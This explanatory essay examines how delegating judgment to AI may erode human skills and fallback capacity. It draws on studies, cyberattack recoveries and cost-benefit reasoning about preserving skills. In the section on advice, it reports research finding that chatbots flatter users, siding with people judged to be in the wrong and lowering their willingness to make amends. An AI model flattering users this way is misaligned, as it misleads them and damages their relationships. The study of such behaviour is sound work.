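A hypothetical example shows what delegating judgment to AI would remove. A benefits officer decides whether to cut the payments of people who missed an appointment. She handles 20 cases in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. She reads each explanation and notices that one mentions a sick child. She phones the parent, weighs the rule against the hardship and writes down her reasons. If the parent appeals, she learns whether the tribunal agreed with her.

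Then the agency buys software that recommends a decision in every case, and gives her 120 cases a day. The software marks three of them as uncertain. If she still spends 24 minutes on each of those, she has about three and a half minutes for each of the other 117.

An official who works from AI summaries has far fewer chances than before to decide which facts matter, because the software has already selected them. She seldom has time to phone anyone or write out her reasons. If appeals go to the team that manages the software, she also stops hearing about her mistakes.

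The officer still decides the three cases a day that the software marks as uncertain, can overrule any of the others, and has to face people who come to the counter to complain. Three difficult cases a day might maintain an experienced officer's skills, but they give her no practice at spotting the software's mistakes in the cases it doesn't mark. Her successor will have to start with the difficult cases without having learned on easy ones.

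A system that routinely takes over exactly where judgment matters most could be worse. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which covers teams of people and robot swarms in emergencies, gives this as its example of moral deskilling. Such a system would take the three hard cases from the officer and leave only the easy ones.

Military commanders may have even less room to judge. Vallor noted that some weapons systems gave their operators only a fraction of a second to veto an attack, and she expected operators to supervise dozens or hundreds of drones at once. She accepted that soldiers have always had to make snap decisions, but thought somebody in the chain of command needed moral expertise to prevent a catastrophe. She didn't think programmers could get this expertise from textbooks, and doubted simulators would feel serious enough to teach it.

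Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disagrees with Vallor about the most likely cause. He thinks technology is more likely to change what institutions can do than to stop the individuals in them from developing good character. In the benefits office, for example, the software might have no way to record that a child was ill. Even a kind and experienced officer couldn't act on it then. More practice wouldn't help her, and the agency would have to restore her power to make exceptions.

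### Advice that takes the user's side

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels with friends or family, and the answers tend to flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with people and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

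Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Each person got a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour in a conflict, then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Experiment | People | Felt in the right, with approval | Willing to repair, with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
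| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, which is the most realistic of the three set-ups. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval. Labelling a reply as AI made people trust it less but didn't significantly change its effect on their judgment.

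These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much the flattery hurt and how much the criticism helped. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared flattering AI with a neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In an extra experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This experiment measured different things from Cheng's, so both results can be right, but it suggests that criticism accounts for some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

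Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, in which those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal problems. Compared with the neutral AI, the flattering one had no measurable effect on intellectual humility, which includes being willing to admit one may be wrong. But its users came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring it over friends and family for advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people.

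Flattery may therefore affect whom people ask about their next quarrel more than how they judge the current one. A friend who has heard about the last three quarrels may say something the user doesn't want to hear. In another of the team's experiments, people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

### How far a chatbot can move a moral view

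A chatbot can also change people's moral judgments when someone instructs it to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the person's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below.

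The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the chatbot argued for leniency, and to 6.8 two weeks later. It rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7 when the chatbot argued for strictness, though only 26 people were in this comparison. Ratings hardly changed after chats about other subjects. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot equally convincing, and the researchers take this as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

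People who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the next time, and this chatbot always argued towards the middle, so their ratings might have become more moderate without it. The researchers say further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also suggest that AI's influence may last longer than other people's, but they didn't have a person make the same arguments. Earlier research cited in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that people incorporate only about 20% to 30% of other people's advice into their own judgments.

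Delegating an action to AI can change people's behaviour even if the AI gives no advice. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal than when they had to specify each action. For example, a manager can tell an AI agent to maximise fees without ever telling it to charge a customer twice.

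These experiments all show that AI influenced people's judgments or behaviour, but none shows that people became worse at judging. To show that, researchers would have to remove the AI after months or years of use and ask people to judge new cases. No such study appears to exist. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that most of the literature on moral deskilling consists of conceptual and narrative reviews. There is therefore almost no direct evidence of long-run loss, and much less than there is for doctors or pilots.

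The benefits agency could adapt the trial outlined earlier for medical trainees, in which half the trainees commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In the final test without the software, the agency would count how often its officers noticed the facts that had decided earlier appeals.

### Arguing, bargaining and holding office

Citizens also need practice in forming a view, arguing for it and bargaining with people who disagree, and those who hold office need practice in answering for decisions that some voters hate. In the 1830s Alexis de Tocqueville argued that Americans learned to govern themselves in town meetings and on juries. John Gastil and colleagues later found that Americans who seldom voted became somewhat more likely to vote after deliberating on a criminal jury. This suggests that practice in one civic activity can carry over to another, though turnout does not measure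 skill.

People could delegate part of their civic judgment to AI. Suppose a resident who objects to a new bus lane has an AI summarise the plan and write her objection, and the council has another AI summarise all 900 objections and draft a compromise. The council may hear from more people than before, and the compromise may be a good one. But the resident hasn't had to answer a neighbour who needs the bus, and the councillors haven't had to find out what each side would give up. They may need that experience at an emergency meeting where they have no draft to work from.

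There is also good evidence that AI can help citizens. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans explain to GPT-4 why they believed a conspiracy theory, and the model answered their particular arguments over three rounds. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. They also became slightly less inclined to believe unrelated conspiracy theories, so some may have learned something more general than the facts of one case.

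In 2026 Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. This raised belief in the theory about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people. Whether an AI corrects or spreads false beliefs therefore depends on who instructs it, and people used to being corrected by a chatbot would still need to recognise a dishonest one.

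Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, tested AI as a mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question, and a model drafted a statement they might all accept. The members then criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants, though, so professionals might have done better.

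The participants in this trial still had to state a view and respond to a draft, which is more practice than many citizens ever get. But the model found the wording that both sides could accept, and learning to do that is much of what a councillor has to learn. The trial didn't test whether the groups could later reach agreement more easily without the model.

### Priests, parties and experts

People have long relied on others for moral and political judgment. Believers asked priests what to do, and many voters followed their party. Someone who asks an AI may be replacing a priest or a party newspaper rather than independent thought. An AI is available at any hour and can explain both sides of a question, which party newspapers seldom did.

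People have long deferred to priests and party officials on moral and civic questions, much as patients trust their doctors. In both cases, the precedent is a convincing reply to worries about individuals who defer to AI, but a weaker one to worries about society as a whole. Priests and party officials got practice by advising others and could teach their successors. If AI replaces them too, fewer people will get that practice. Human advisers often abused their position, though, so the older arrangement was not ideal either.

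A more hopeful proposal is to delegate technical work so that people have more time for moral judgment. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that armed forces should train people's judgment and treat it as a limited resource. The paper points out that a system may correctly identify someone as a lawful target but miss reasons not to attack. An officer with less routine work might give those reasons more attention. Vallor herself suggested using AI to show soldiers morally important features of a battlefield and to give them feedback on their decisions.

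Vallor (2011), in *Carebots and Caregivers*, argued that robots might deprive carers of the moral benefits of caring for someone, or help them keep caring. A robot that lifts a frail man out of bed might leave his daughter with more patience to talk to him, or lead her to visit less often.

Suppose the benefits officer originally spent half of her 24 minutes per case checking forms and adding up income. If software did only that part, she could spend all 24 minutes on judgment, twice as long as before. Or the agency could give her 40 cases a day, leaving her the same 12 minutes for judgment in each. An agency that bought the software to save money would probably give her the 40 cases.

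## What happens when automated systems fail and people take over

An agency that has cut its staff to the number it needs when its software is working may not learn what the remaining officers can do without the software until it fails. Such failures are the closest thing to a direct test of fallback capacity, because people have to keep a real service running without their usual tools. But nobody has measured the staff's skills beforehand, and investigators mostly rely on what people remember afterwards.

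### Closing the breakers by hand in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers who had broken into the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Controllers at the companies watched their cursors move by themselves. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how the attackers also tried to prevent a recovery by wiping computers, flooding a call centre with calls and overwriting the software in the devices that carry commands to the substations. The controllers could no longer close the breakers from their desks, however well they knew the grid.

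The companies sent out crews to close the breakers by hand, and all customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. The crews could do this because the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era. An American official quoted by E&E News said that the people in the trucks "knew where to go".

The crews were lucky that the attackers had left the grid itself almost undamaged, so they mostly just had to find the open breakers and close them. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, add that the weather was unusually mild and that people in the area were used to power cuts. SANS warned that companies more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

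Without those crews, the outage would probably have lasted until other companies sent people or engineers replaced the damaged devices. Replacing the devices took so long that the companies were still working the substations by hand more than two months later. Dragos' *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* reports that they went without automation for almost a year. A company therefore needs enough people to run its substations by hand for months, as well as on the first night. That is harder for a company whose substations are scattered across several American states.

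### Filing cabinets at Norsk Hydro

On 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through the network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files, and the attackers demand money for the key. The attack hit 160 sites, according to IMD's *Northmen vs. pirates*. The company refused to pay. It shut down its network and switched many plants to manual procedures. Staff took reference manuals out of filing cabinets and called in retired employees.

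Most of Hydro's divisions kept producing close to normal amounts, though with much more labour, according to *2019*, a page of its company history. A week after the attack, the division that shapes aluminium to customers' orders was running at only 70% to 80% of normal, and the unit that makes building systems had almost stopped. One likely reason is that a smelter makes much the same metal every day, while a plant that makes window frames has to know what each customer ordered.

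By 5 April most of Norsk Hydro's output was normal or nearly so, but billing and reporting were still delayed (Winant 2019, *Norsk Hydro's production near normal after cyber attack*). BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record* puts the cost of the attack at about NOK 800 million, of which insurance covered about NOK 712 million.

This was an easier test than the term "manual production" suggests, because workers had to replace the software that handled orders and planning but didn't have to run a smelter without electronics. The factories' own systems were separate from the office network, which helped them keep going, according to *Ransomware taught key lessons*, an article from Havtil, a Norwegian safety regulator. Plants that called in retired employees would presumably have recovered more slowly without them. The size of the difference is unknown because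 the published accounts leave out how many came back and what they did.

### Irish hospitals on paper

On 14 May 2021, ransomware struck the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service. The HSE switched off all its computer systems to contain the attack. Staff went back to pen and paper and couldn't look up records or test results, according to HHS, the US health department. The Stack reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery.

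Doctors and nurses still knew how to examine and treat patients. Many knew how to work with paper charts, because much of the Irish health service had never fully replaced them. But they lacked information, such as the previous month's scan or that morning's blood test. The Rotunda, a maternity hospital in Dublin that had moved to electronic records, cancelled most outpatient visits for women less than 36 weeks pregnant.

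Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) took 130 days to restore its systems after the 2021 ransomware attack, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). The average for such attacks was 70 days. Recovery might have taken much longer if the attackers had not given the HSE the decryption key after six days. PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), concluded that without the key the HSE would probably have lost a lot of data.

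If nobody had remembered how to run a ward on paper, staff could probably have learned the forms within days, though with more mistakes. The loss would be much worse in a hospital that had let AI take over reading its scans, because nobody there could interpret the images even after technicians recovered them.

The effect on patients is easier to measure across many attacks. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay (2023) studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. About 3 in 100 Medicare patients admitted to hospital normally die there, compared with about 4 in 100 of those already in hospital when an attack began. The estimate is uncertain because the study covered few deaths, and it can't show how many of the extra deaths were due to missing information and how many to staff being out of practice.

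Ukraine's old switches, Hydro's retired employees and Ireland's paper charts were all left over from earlier ways of working. Organisations will lose such leftovers as they modernise unless someone deliberately keeps them.

### Skills that organisations keep on purpose

A few organisations do pay to preserve a skill or a piece of equipment that they seldom need.

| What they preserve | How often they practise or test | Cost | Evidence that it works |
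|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation by the stars, US Naval Academy | About three hours of lessons when it returned in 2015 | Probably small | No published test of how much graduates remember |
| Flying by hand, airlines | Varies by airline, plus simulator sessions | Mainly simulator time | Pilots with more recent practice fly more accurately |
| Restarting a dead grid, North America | Each special generator at least every three years | About $70 million a year in the largest regional market | Tests find faults, but don't guarantee success |
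| Shrine carpentry, Ise in Japan | Every 20 years | About ¥55 billion for the 2013 rebuilding | Carpenters still do it after 1,300 years, with one long gap |

To navigate by the stars, a sailor measures the angle between a star and the horizon with a sextant and notes the exact time. An almanac gives the point on Earth that the star was directly above at that moment. Everyone who sees the star at the same angle is somewhere on a circle around that point, and the circles for two or three stars cross at the ship's position. An error of a sixtieth of a degree in the angle moves a circle by one nautical mile, and an error of four seconds in the time can move it as far.

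The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its curriculum in 1998, when satellite navigation had made it seem unnecessary, and brought it back because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. The reinstated training lasts three hours, which is enough to explain the method but hardly enough to become good at using it on a rolling deck. Restarting was fairly easy because the method is in books and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it.

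In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, and it has since repeated the advice. In 2016 a government inspector found that the agency had no adequate way to check whether pilots were keeping up the skill. Pilots also usually can't practise hand flying at cruising height on ordinary flights. Aircraft there may pass only 1,000 feet above one another, so the rules generally require an autopilot to hold the altitude. The crew of Air France 447 had to take over at that height, a situation pilots can sensibly practise only in a simulator.

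### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps and fans, so after a total blackout they can't start by themselves. A few have batteries or diesel engines that let them do a "black start". Operators use these stations to start others nearby, build up separate islands of power and then join the islands together.

NERC's *EOP-005-2*, an earlier version of the North American rules, required a test at least once every three years to show that each black-start generator could start without help from the grid. PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States, spends roughly a dollar per person a year on black-start services. Most of that goes to keeping the equipment ready, and much less goes to practice.

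Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids on 28 April 2025, after both lost power shortly after 12:30. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributed the blackout to a combination of causes, including poor voltage control. Some of the first attempts at a black start, in which generators start without power from the grid, failed. By 15:30 Spain had eight islands, or separately powered sections of the grid, running. Power Peak Digest reports that operators had fully restored the Portuguese transmission grid by 00:22, after about 12 hours, and the Spanish one by 04:00, after about 15½ hours. They managed this despite the failed starts partly because they could also draw power from neighbouring countries.

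Operators in Spain and Portugal still had their computers during the blackout, so it didn't show whether they could work without them. The attack in Ukraine led American regulators to ask whether American power companies could restart a grid without remote control. FERC (2017), the US energy regulator, questioned eight companies, and all said they could, though it would take longer and need many more people. Some planned to have staff mark the state of the grid on paper diagrams with coloured pins. Others would send people who normally maintain power lines to read meters in substations.

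But most of the eight companies had never included a loss of remote control in their restoration drills. FERC had also picked companies that it considered competent, so others may be less prepared. The few that had tried such a drill found that people in unfamiliar roles needed refresher training, for example, and that the forms for recording meter readings needed improving. A company can fix such problems cheaply, but a written plan wouldn't have revealed them.

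### A shrine that carpenters rebuild every twenty years

The Ise shrine has two adjacent plots for each of its main buildings. Every 20 years, carpenters build a new copy on the empty plot, then take down the old one. The first rebuilding was in 690, and the next will finish in 2033. At this interval, a carpenter can help with one rebuilding in their twenties, lead the next in their forties and advise on a third in their sixties.

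Carpenters at Ise maintain their general skill through ordinary jobs, while the shrine's 20-year rebuilding cycle gives them a reason to pass on what is particular to it. Ise is therefore weaker evidence than people often suggest that regular rebuilding alone keeps a craft alive. Civil wars interrupted the main rebuildings for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, so by the end nobody alive had worked on the last one. Carpenters were able to start again because they had records and because others had kept building in wood elsewhere, though some details probably changed. Even today, a carpenter who worked only at Ise would be badly out of practice after 20 years. The makers of Fogbank had stopped for nearly as long, about 18 years, but they had no similar work to keep them in practice and most of them had left.

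### When an AI service disappears

The best measurement of the effect of suddenly losing access to AI comes from Italy. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data in ChatGPT, and the company blocked access there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries, using public records of their work on the website GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered.

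Such a fast recovery suggests the programmers hadn't forgotten how to program, which is unsurprising because ChatGPT was only four months old. But Italians also started making more use of tools that bypass such blocks, so some programmers may have recovered by getting ChatGPT back. In a later version of the study, less experienced programmers produced more and better work for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones completed less of their routine work.

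No study from 2026 appears to have measured what professionals could still do during an AI outage. Providers publish how long their services were down, but this doesn't show how well users worked without them. Outages are useful to researchers because their timing has little to do with the people they affect. A hospital could compare unaided diagnoses on those days with diagnoses from before it adopted the AI. Most outages last only hours, though, so people can switch to another provider or put off difficult work until the next day. This makes a short outage a much easier test than the months Ukrainian crews spent working by hand.

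### When there is nothing to take over

In the cases where people took over successfully, they had done the work recently or had someone beside them who had, and the equipment could still be worked by hand. Either condition can be missing without the other. A navigator who had three hours of lessons ten years ago may get lost even with an excellent sextant. At a substation whose breakers respond only to software, even an experienced crew can do little. Drills are useful partly because they show which condition is missing. National reserves of specialists could supply skilled people, but those people would still need equipment that works by hand.

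Some systems have no manual mode. The cyberattack on Ireland's health service interrupted radiotherapy for more than 500 cancer patients. A radiotherapy machine shapes its beam and aims it from several angles according to a computer plan for each patient, which even the most skilled doctor can't do by hand. Doctors could still decide who was most at risk from a delay, and some urgent patients continued treatment at private hospitals, using machines on a network that the attack hadn't reached.

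## Which skills to keep, and how to rebuild without machines

Doctors could not learn to aim a radiotherapy beam by hand, so a hospital would waste its money by paying for them to practice. The choice is harder for most other skills, because practice would help but costs money every year.

A skill is worth keeping in practice if people would need longer to regain it than they can manage without it, and if the practice prevents more loss than it costs. In symbols, both of these have to be true:

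R > W and p × L × s > C.

R is the time people need to regain the skill, and W is the time society can do without it. The yearly chance of needing the skill while the machines are down is p, and L is the loss if nobody has it. Practised people would prevent a share s of that loss, and keeping them in practice costs C a year.

### Water, penicillin and tax returns

The table applies the rule to three skills, mostly with invented figures.

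| | Running a town's water works by hand | Making penicillin | Preparing simple tax returns by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society can do without it for | 3 days | 6 months | 6 months |
| Time to regain it | 2 months | 3 years | 1 month |
| Yearly loss avoided | $280,000 | $80 million | Little |
| Yearly cost of practice | $100,000 | $10 million | Not needed |
| Keep in practice? | Yes | Yes | No |

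The town has 100,000 people, and its tanks and some tanker lorries could supply them for three days. The automation has a 1 in 200 chance each year of failing for a week. Going without tap water costs $100 per person per day, so a week-long failure would cost $70 million. Practised operators would prevent 80% of that loss.

A hypothetical country of 50 million people imports all its penicillin and holds six months' stock. The United States took roughly three years to get from laboratory quantities in 1941 to mass production in 1944. A long interruption has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year and would kill 10,000 people, with each life valued at $5 million. A working plant would prevent 80% of that loss. Austria made a similar choice in 2020, when it agreed to pay €50 million to help keep penicillin production at a plant in Tyrol for ten years.

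People could wait to relearn how to prepare tax returns until the machines fail, because a government can postpone the deadline. The United States moved its deadline from April to July in 2020. But people could realistically relearn the work in a month only while some experts remain to teach it.

Practice at the water works, the most familiar case, is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a failure is at least about 1 in 560. The margin is wider for penicillin, where practice is worthwhile down to a chance of 1 in 4,000.

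A country can also give itself more time to rebuild a skill by storing more of the product. According to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), the United States has been unable since 2013 to make enriched uranium that is not bound by promises of peaceful use. It has enough in stock to make tritium, a gas used in warheads, until the early 2040s, and enough to fuel naval reactors into the 2050s. It extended the supply for tritium by diluting uranium that was more highly enriched but unsuitable for weapons.

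Fifteen years or more may not be enough time to build an enrichment plant. In 2018 the department planned to finish a different uranium facility in Tennessee by 2025, and it now expects to finish it in January 2032. Anyone who estimates R should allow for similar delays.

### People who can check the machines

The rule assumes that people know when the machine has failed. If an AI system starts missing a rare kind of tumour, it may be months before anyone notices, so a hospital needs people who can check it continuously. But checking the system takes far fewer people than taking over its work.

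Breast screening rules give a rough idea of how much work people would need to keep doing to stay in practice. Readers in the British screening programme have to interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year, while American rules require 960 over two years. Suppose an AI system reads two million mammograms a year, and people read a random 1% of them without seeing its results. Those 20,000 readings would keep four people in practice by the British standard, or about 40 by the American one.

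That may be enough to discover that the system has got worse. If the country also wanted 400 readers who could take over, people would have to read nearly 10% of the mammograms to meet the American standard, and all of them to meet the British one. Old images with known outcomes could supply much of the practice more cheaply, though readers would know that no patient was waiting for the result.

### Skills that nobody thought to list

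One objection is that nobody can know in advance which skills will matter. A committee listing in 1860 what the Royal Navy should preserve would probably not have included the difference between lemons and limes. The makers of Fogbank didn't know that their product depended on an impurity.

The objection is weakest for the skills whose loss would do harm fastest. People need water, power, food and emergency medicine every day, so the skills that supply them are fairly easy to list. Predicting which obscure industrial process a country will need in twenty years is much harder, but there is usually more time to relearn it.

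General skills help in that case. Suppose keeping fifty rare processes in practice would cost $2 million a year each, or $100 million in total. A country might instead spend $20 million on chemists, machinists and engineers who could halve the time needed to regain any of them. If a process would normally take four years to regain and society can do without it for only three, these people would cut the recovery time to two. Fogbank gives this approach some support, since scientists who had never made the material worked out what was wrong with it.

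### Recovering from a collapse

All of this assumes that most of society still works. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord considers much worse disasters, and still expects civilisation to recover from most that leave survivors. He points out that isolated peoples have established civilisations at least seven times. Survivors today would also have domesticated crops and animals, and it is easier to reforge iron from old railings than to smelt it from ore.

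Ord's examples show that people can build a civilisation without being taught how, though doing so took thousands of years. This makes a permanent collapse seem less likely, but it is little comfort to people living through one. The founders of those civilisations also started out knowing how to feed themselves from the land around them.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also thinks recovery is likely, even after enormous losses of life. His main worry is that if people burn the rest of the easily reached coal, which the first industrial countries relied on, survivors may find it harder to industrialise again.

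A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million, far more than the population of any early civilisation. But a specialist trade with 4,000 members would have about 40 left if they survived at random, probably too far apart to work together. A trade with 50 members would have a 60% chance of losing everyone (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). Delegating work to AI beforehand would shrink many trades towards that size, so it weakens the case for a quick recovery more than the case for an eventual one.

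In *The Knowledge* (2014), the scientist Lewis Dartnell tried to write down what survivors of a collapse would need to know. He expects that they could live on leftover food, fuel and tools for a while as they relearned how to make things. He covers basics such as lime, soap, glass and charcoal, and looks for ways to skip some stages of technological development. He puts most weight on the scientific method, because survivors could use it to rediscover what the book leaves out.

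Dartnell also retells the story of Thomas Thwaites, a designer who tried to make a cheap electric toaster from raw materials. Thwaites had libraries, experts and trains to help him, but the work still took months, and the toaster failed within seconds of being plugged into the mains.

Survivors would need food before they could rebuild anything. Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) estimated that if the world lost its electricity and industry, yields of four major crops would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, while farmers rationed the remaining fuel and fertiliser. Once those stocks ran out, yields would be 35% to 48% below normal. Most African countries would lose less, because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

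More than half of humanity could survive the loss of nearly half the harvest. Emily Cassidy and colleagues found in 2013 that people directly eat only about 55% of the calories in the world's crops, while most of the rest feeds animals. A harvest of 52% to 65% of normal could therefore come close to supplying the calories people now eat directly from crops. But people would have to move the grain without lorries, and farmers in the worst-hit regions would lose up to three-quarters of their yield. Those farmers would also have to work without machines, which few people in rich countries have ever done.

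### An AI model on a laptop

An AI model can try to answer questions that Dartnell didn't anticipate in his book. But most people use AI that runs in distant data centres, and would lose access if the power or the network failed. A town would need to have a model on its own computer beforehand.

This is possible today because some developers publish models that anyone can download. A model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, takes up 15 gigabytes at half a byte each, and a good laptop can run it. Running the laptop for eight hours at 60 watts uses about half a kilowatt-hour, which a 200-watt solar panel can supply on a fairly sunny day.

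Laptops are harder to replace than the electricity to run them. If a town stored 100 laptops and 10% of those still working failed each year, it would have about 35 working laptops after ten years and one or two after forty. Nobody in the town could make a new chip. Even the American nuclear weapons programme gets its radiation-hardened chips from a single site in New Mexico. According to the Department of Energy, all the silicon chips made there pass through two machines that their manufacturer no longer supports, and adding two modern ones would cost about $400 million.

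Now suppose the laptop works, and 10,000 people ask the model on it how to make their river water safe. Its correct answer is that they can make a chlorine disinfectant by passing an electric current through salt water. At 20 litres of water per person a day and 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, they need 400 grams of chlorine a day. Making that much takes roughly 1.4 kilograms of salt and 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

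The townspeople still have to find salt, a source of direct current and electrodes that won't corrode within days. They have to filter mud out of the water before adding chlorine, because mud uses it up, and let the hydrogen escape safely. Then someone has to test the treated water. Someone relying only on the model's answer probably wouldn't notice a misplaced decimal point, but a person with a test kit could catch the mistake before anyone fell ill.

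An offline model would therefore help most in the first few years, while the hardware and leftover supplies last. Survivors would be sensible to use that time to train teachers and copy the most important answers onto paper. Whether AI improves the odds of rebuilding overall also depends on how many skills people gave up before the disaster because they had AI. Researchers could test how much an offline model helps at fairly low cost, by giving some groups the model and others a printed manual and asking each group to produce clean water within a week.

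Some planners already pair stored knowledge with people who can use it. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Innovating Healthcare Resilience* describes a US health department prize competition to create a store of tested manufacturing files for medical supplies and a network of manufacturers that can make the supplies in an emergency. It is still a competition for designs, so it doesn't show how well such a network would perform.

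### Reserves of people

Private firms have little reason to keep skills mainly for other people's emergencies, so most reserves of specialists depend on public money or volunteers. The clearest attempt to preserve a skill through practice is in the U.S. Code, whose *Stockpile responsiveness program* section makes it national policy to "continually exercise" the ability to design and produce nuclear weapons, and to pass skills from one generation of designers to the next.

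Designers practise by quickly turning new ideas into prototypes, then testing them without a nuclear explosion. The programme received $69.9 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 and 2025, about 0.4% of the weapons budget. The government also spent about $40 million in 2025 through a budget line that is mostly for archives, where AI tools help to index old documents. The government therefore funds both tacit and codified knowledge, and spends more on the tacit kind.

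The programme's results are hard to judge because the designers can't test a new warhead by exploding it. Its purpose has also widened. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, reports that the government is merging such work into a larger programme meant to deliver new weapons faster. The government asked for $499 million for the larger programme for 2027, up from $305 million for the offices being merged. People who want fewer nuclear weapons can fairly object that practising weapon design has become a way to get more weapons.

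More practice doesn't guarantee that there will be more people to take over the work. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) shows that the budget request includes no money for the agency's academic programmes, which received $100 million the year before. These programmes fund university centres and fellowships that lead students towards the weapons laboratories. The Government Accountability Office also reported that the agency's science and technology plan focused on buildings, and that a full analysis of its workforce would help it plan.

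The EU Cybersecurity Reserve buys skills that people already use in other work. It keeps private companies on call to help governments and essential services, such as hospitals and energy companies, recover from serious cyberattacks. The European Commission is providing €36 million over three years, or less than three cents per EU resident a year. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, a country that has no emergency can use the services for prevention, so the money isn't wasted in a quiet year. There appears to be no published evaluation of how the reserve performs in a real attack. A very large attack would be the hardest test, because the companies' ordinary customers would want help at the same time.

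Estonia relies partly on volunteers for its cyber defence. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Cyber security* page says that the Cyber Defence Unit, founded in 2011, brings together computer specialists who volunteer their skills. The unit is a small part of a voluntary defence force of about 18,000 members, according to the Estonian Defence League's *General info*. Members who live abroad can take part online. If an attack disrupts a critical service, RIA, the state information-system authority, can call on a reserve of these volunteers and government experts.

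Estonia's volunteers cost little because their employers pay them to practise every working day. Their unit is therefore a good model for skills that employers still pay for, but it would work badly for dosing chlorine by hand, which no employer would pay anyone to practise. Estonia hasn't published before-and-after tests that would show how much the unit adds.

Finland prepares more broadly. Its National Emergency Supply Agency, funded by a levy on energy, stockpiles grain, fuel and medical supplies and plans with the companies that would have to keep working in a crisis. For many years the levy on electricity was 0.013 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 65 cents a year for a household that used 5,000 kilowatt-hours. Since 1961 Finland has also sent politicians, managers and officials on national defence courses lasting several weeks, so that they know one another before an emergency.

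The pandemic tested the Finnish system, with mixed results. In March 2020 the agency could open existing stocks of protective equipment while other countries were searching for masks. It then bought millions of masks that proved unsuitable for hospitals, and its director left. The stocks gave the country time, but the agency still needed people who could judge a supplier quickly.

### Four proposals for AI

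Regulators could require professionals to do some of their work without AI. In 2025, Van de Sande and colleagues recommended scheduled practice without AI for endoscopists. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers proposed that AI systems should sometimes leave tasks to people even when the systems could do them.

The main objection to having doctors practise without AI is that some patients would get worse examinations. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by four percentage points, as it did in the American veterans' hospitals, doing one examination in ten without it would lower the average rate by 0.4 points. Doctors would miss adenomas in about four more patients per thousand. A hospital could avoid much of this harm by running the AI on the recording before the patient leaves, though that would take more time.

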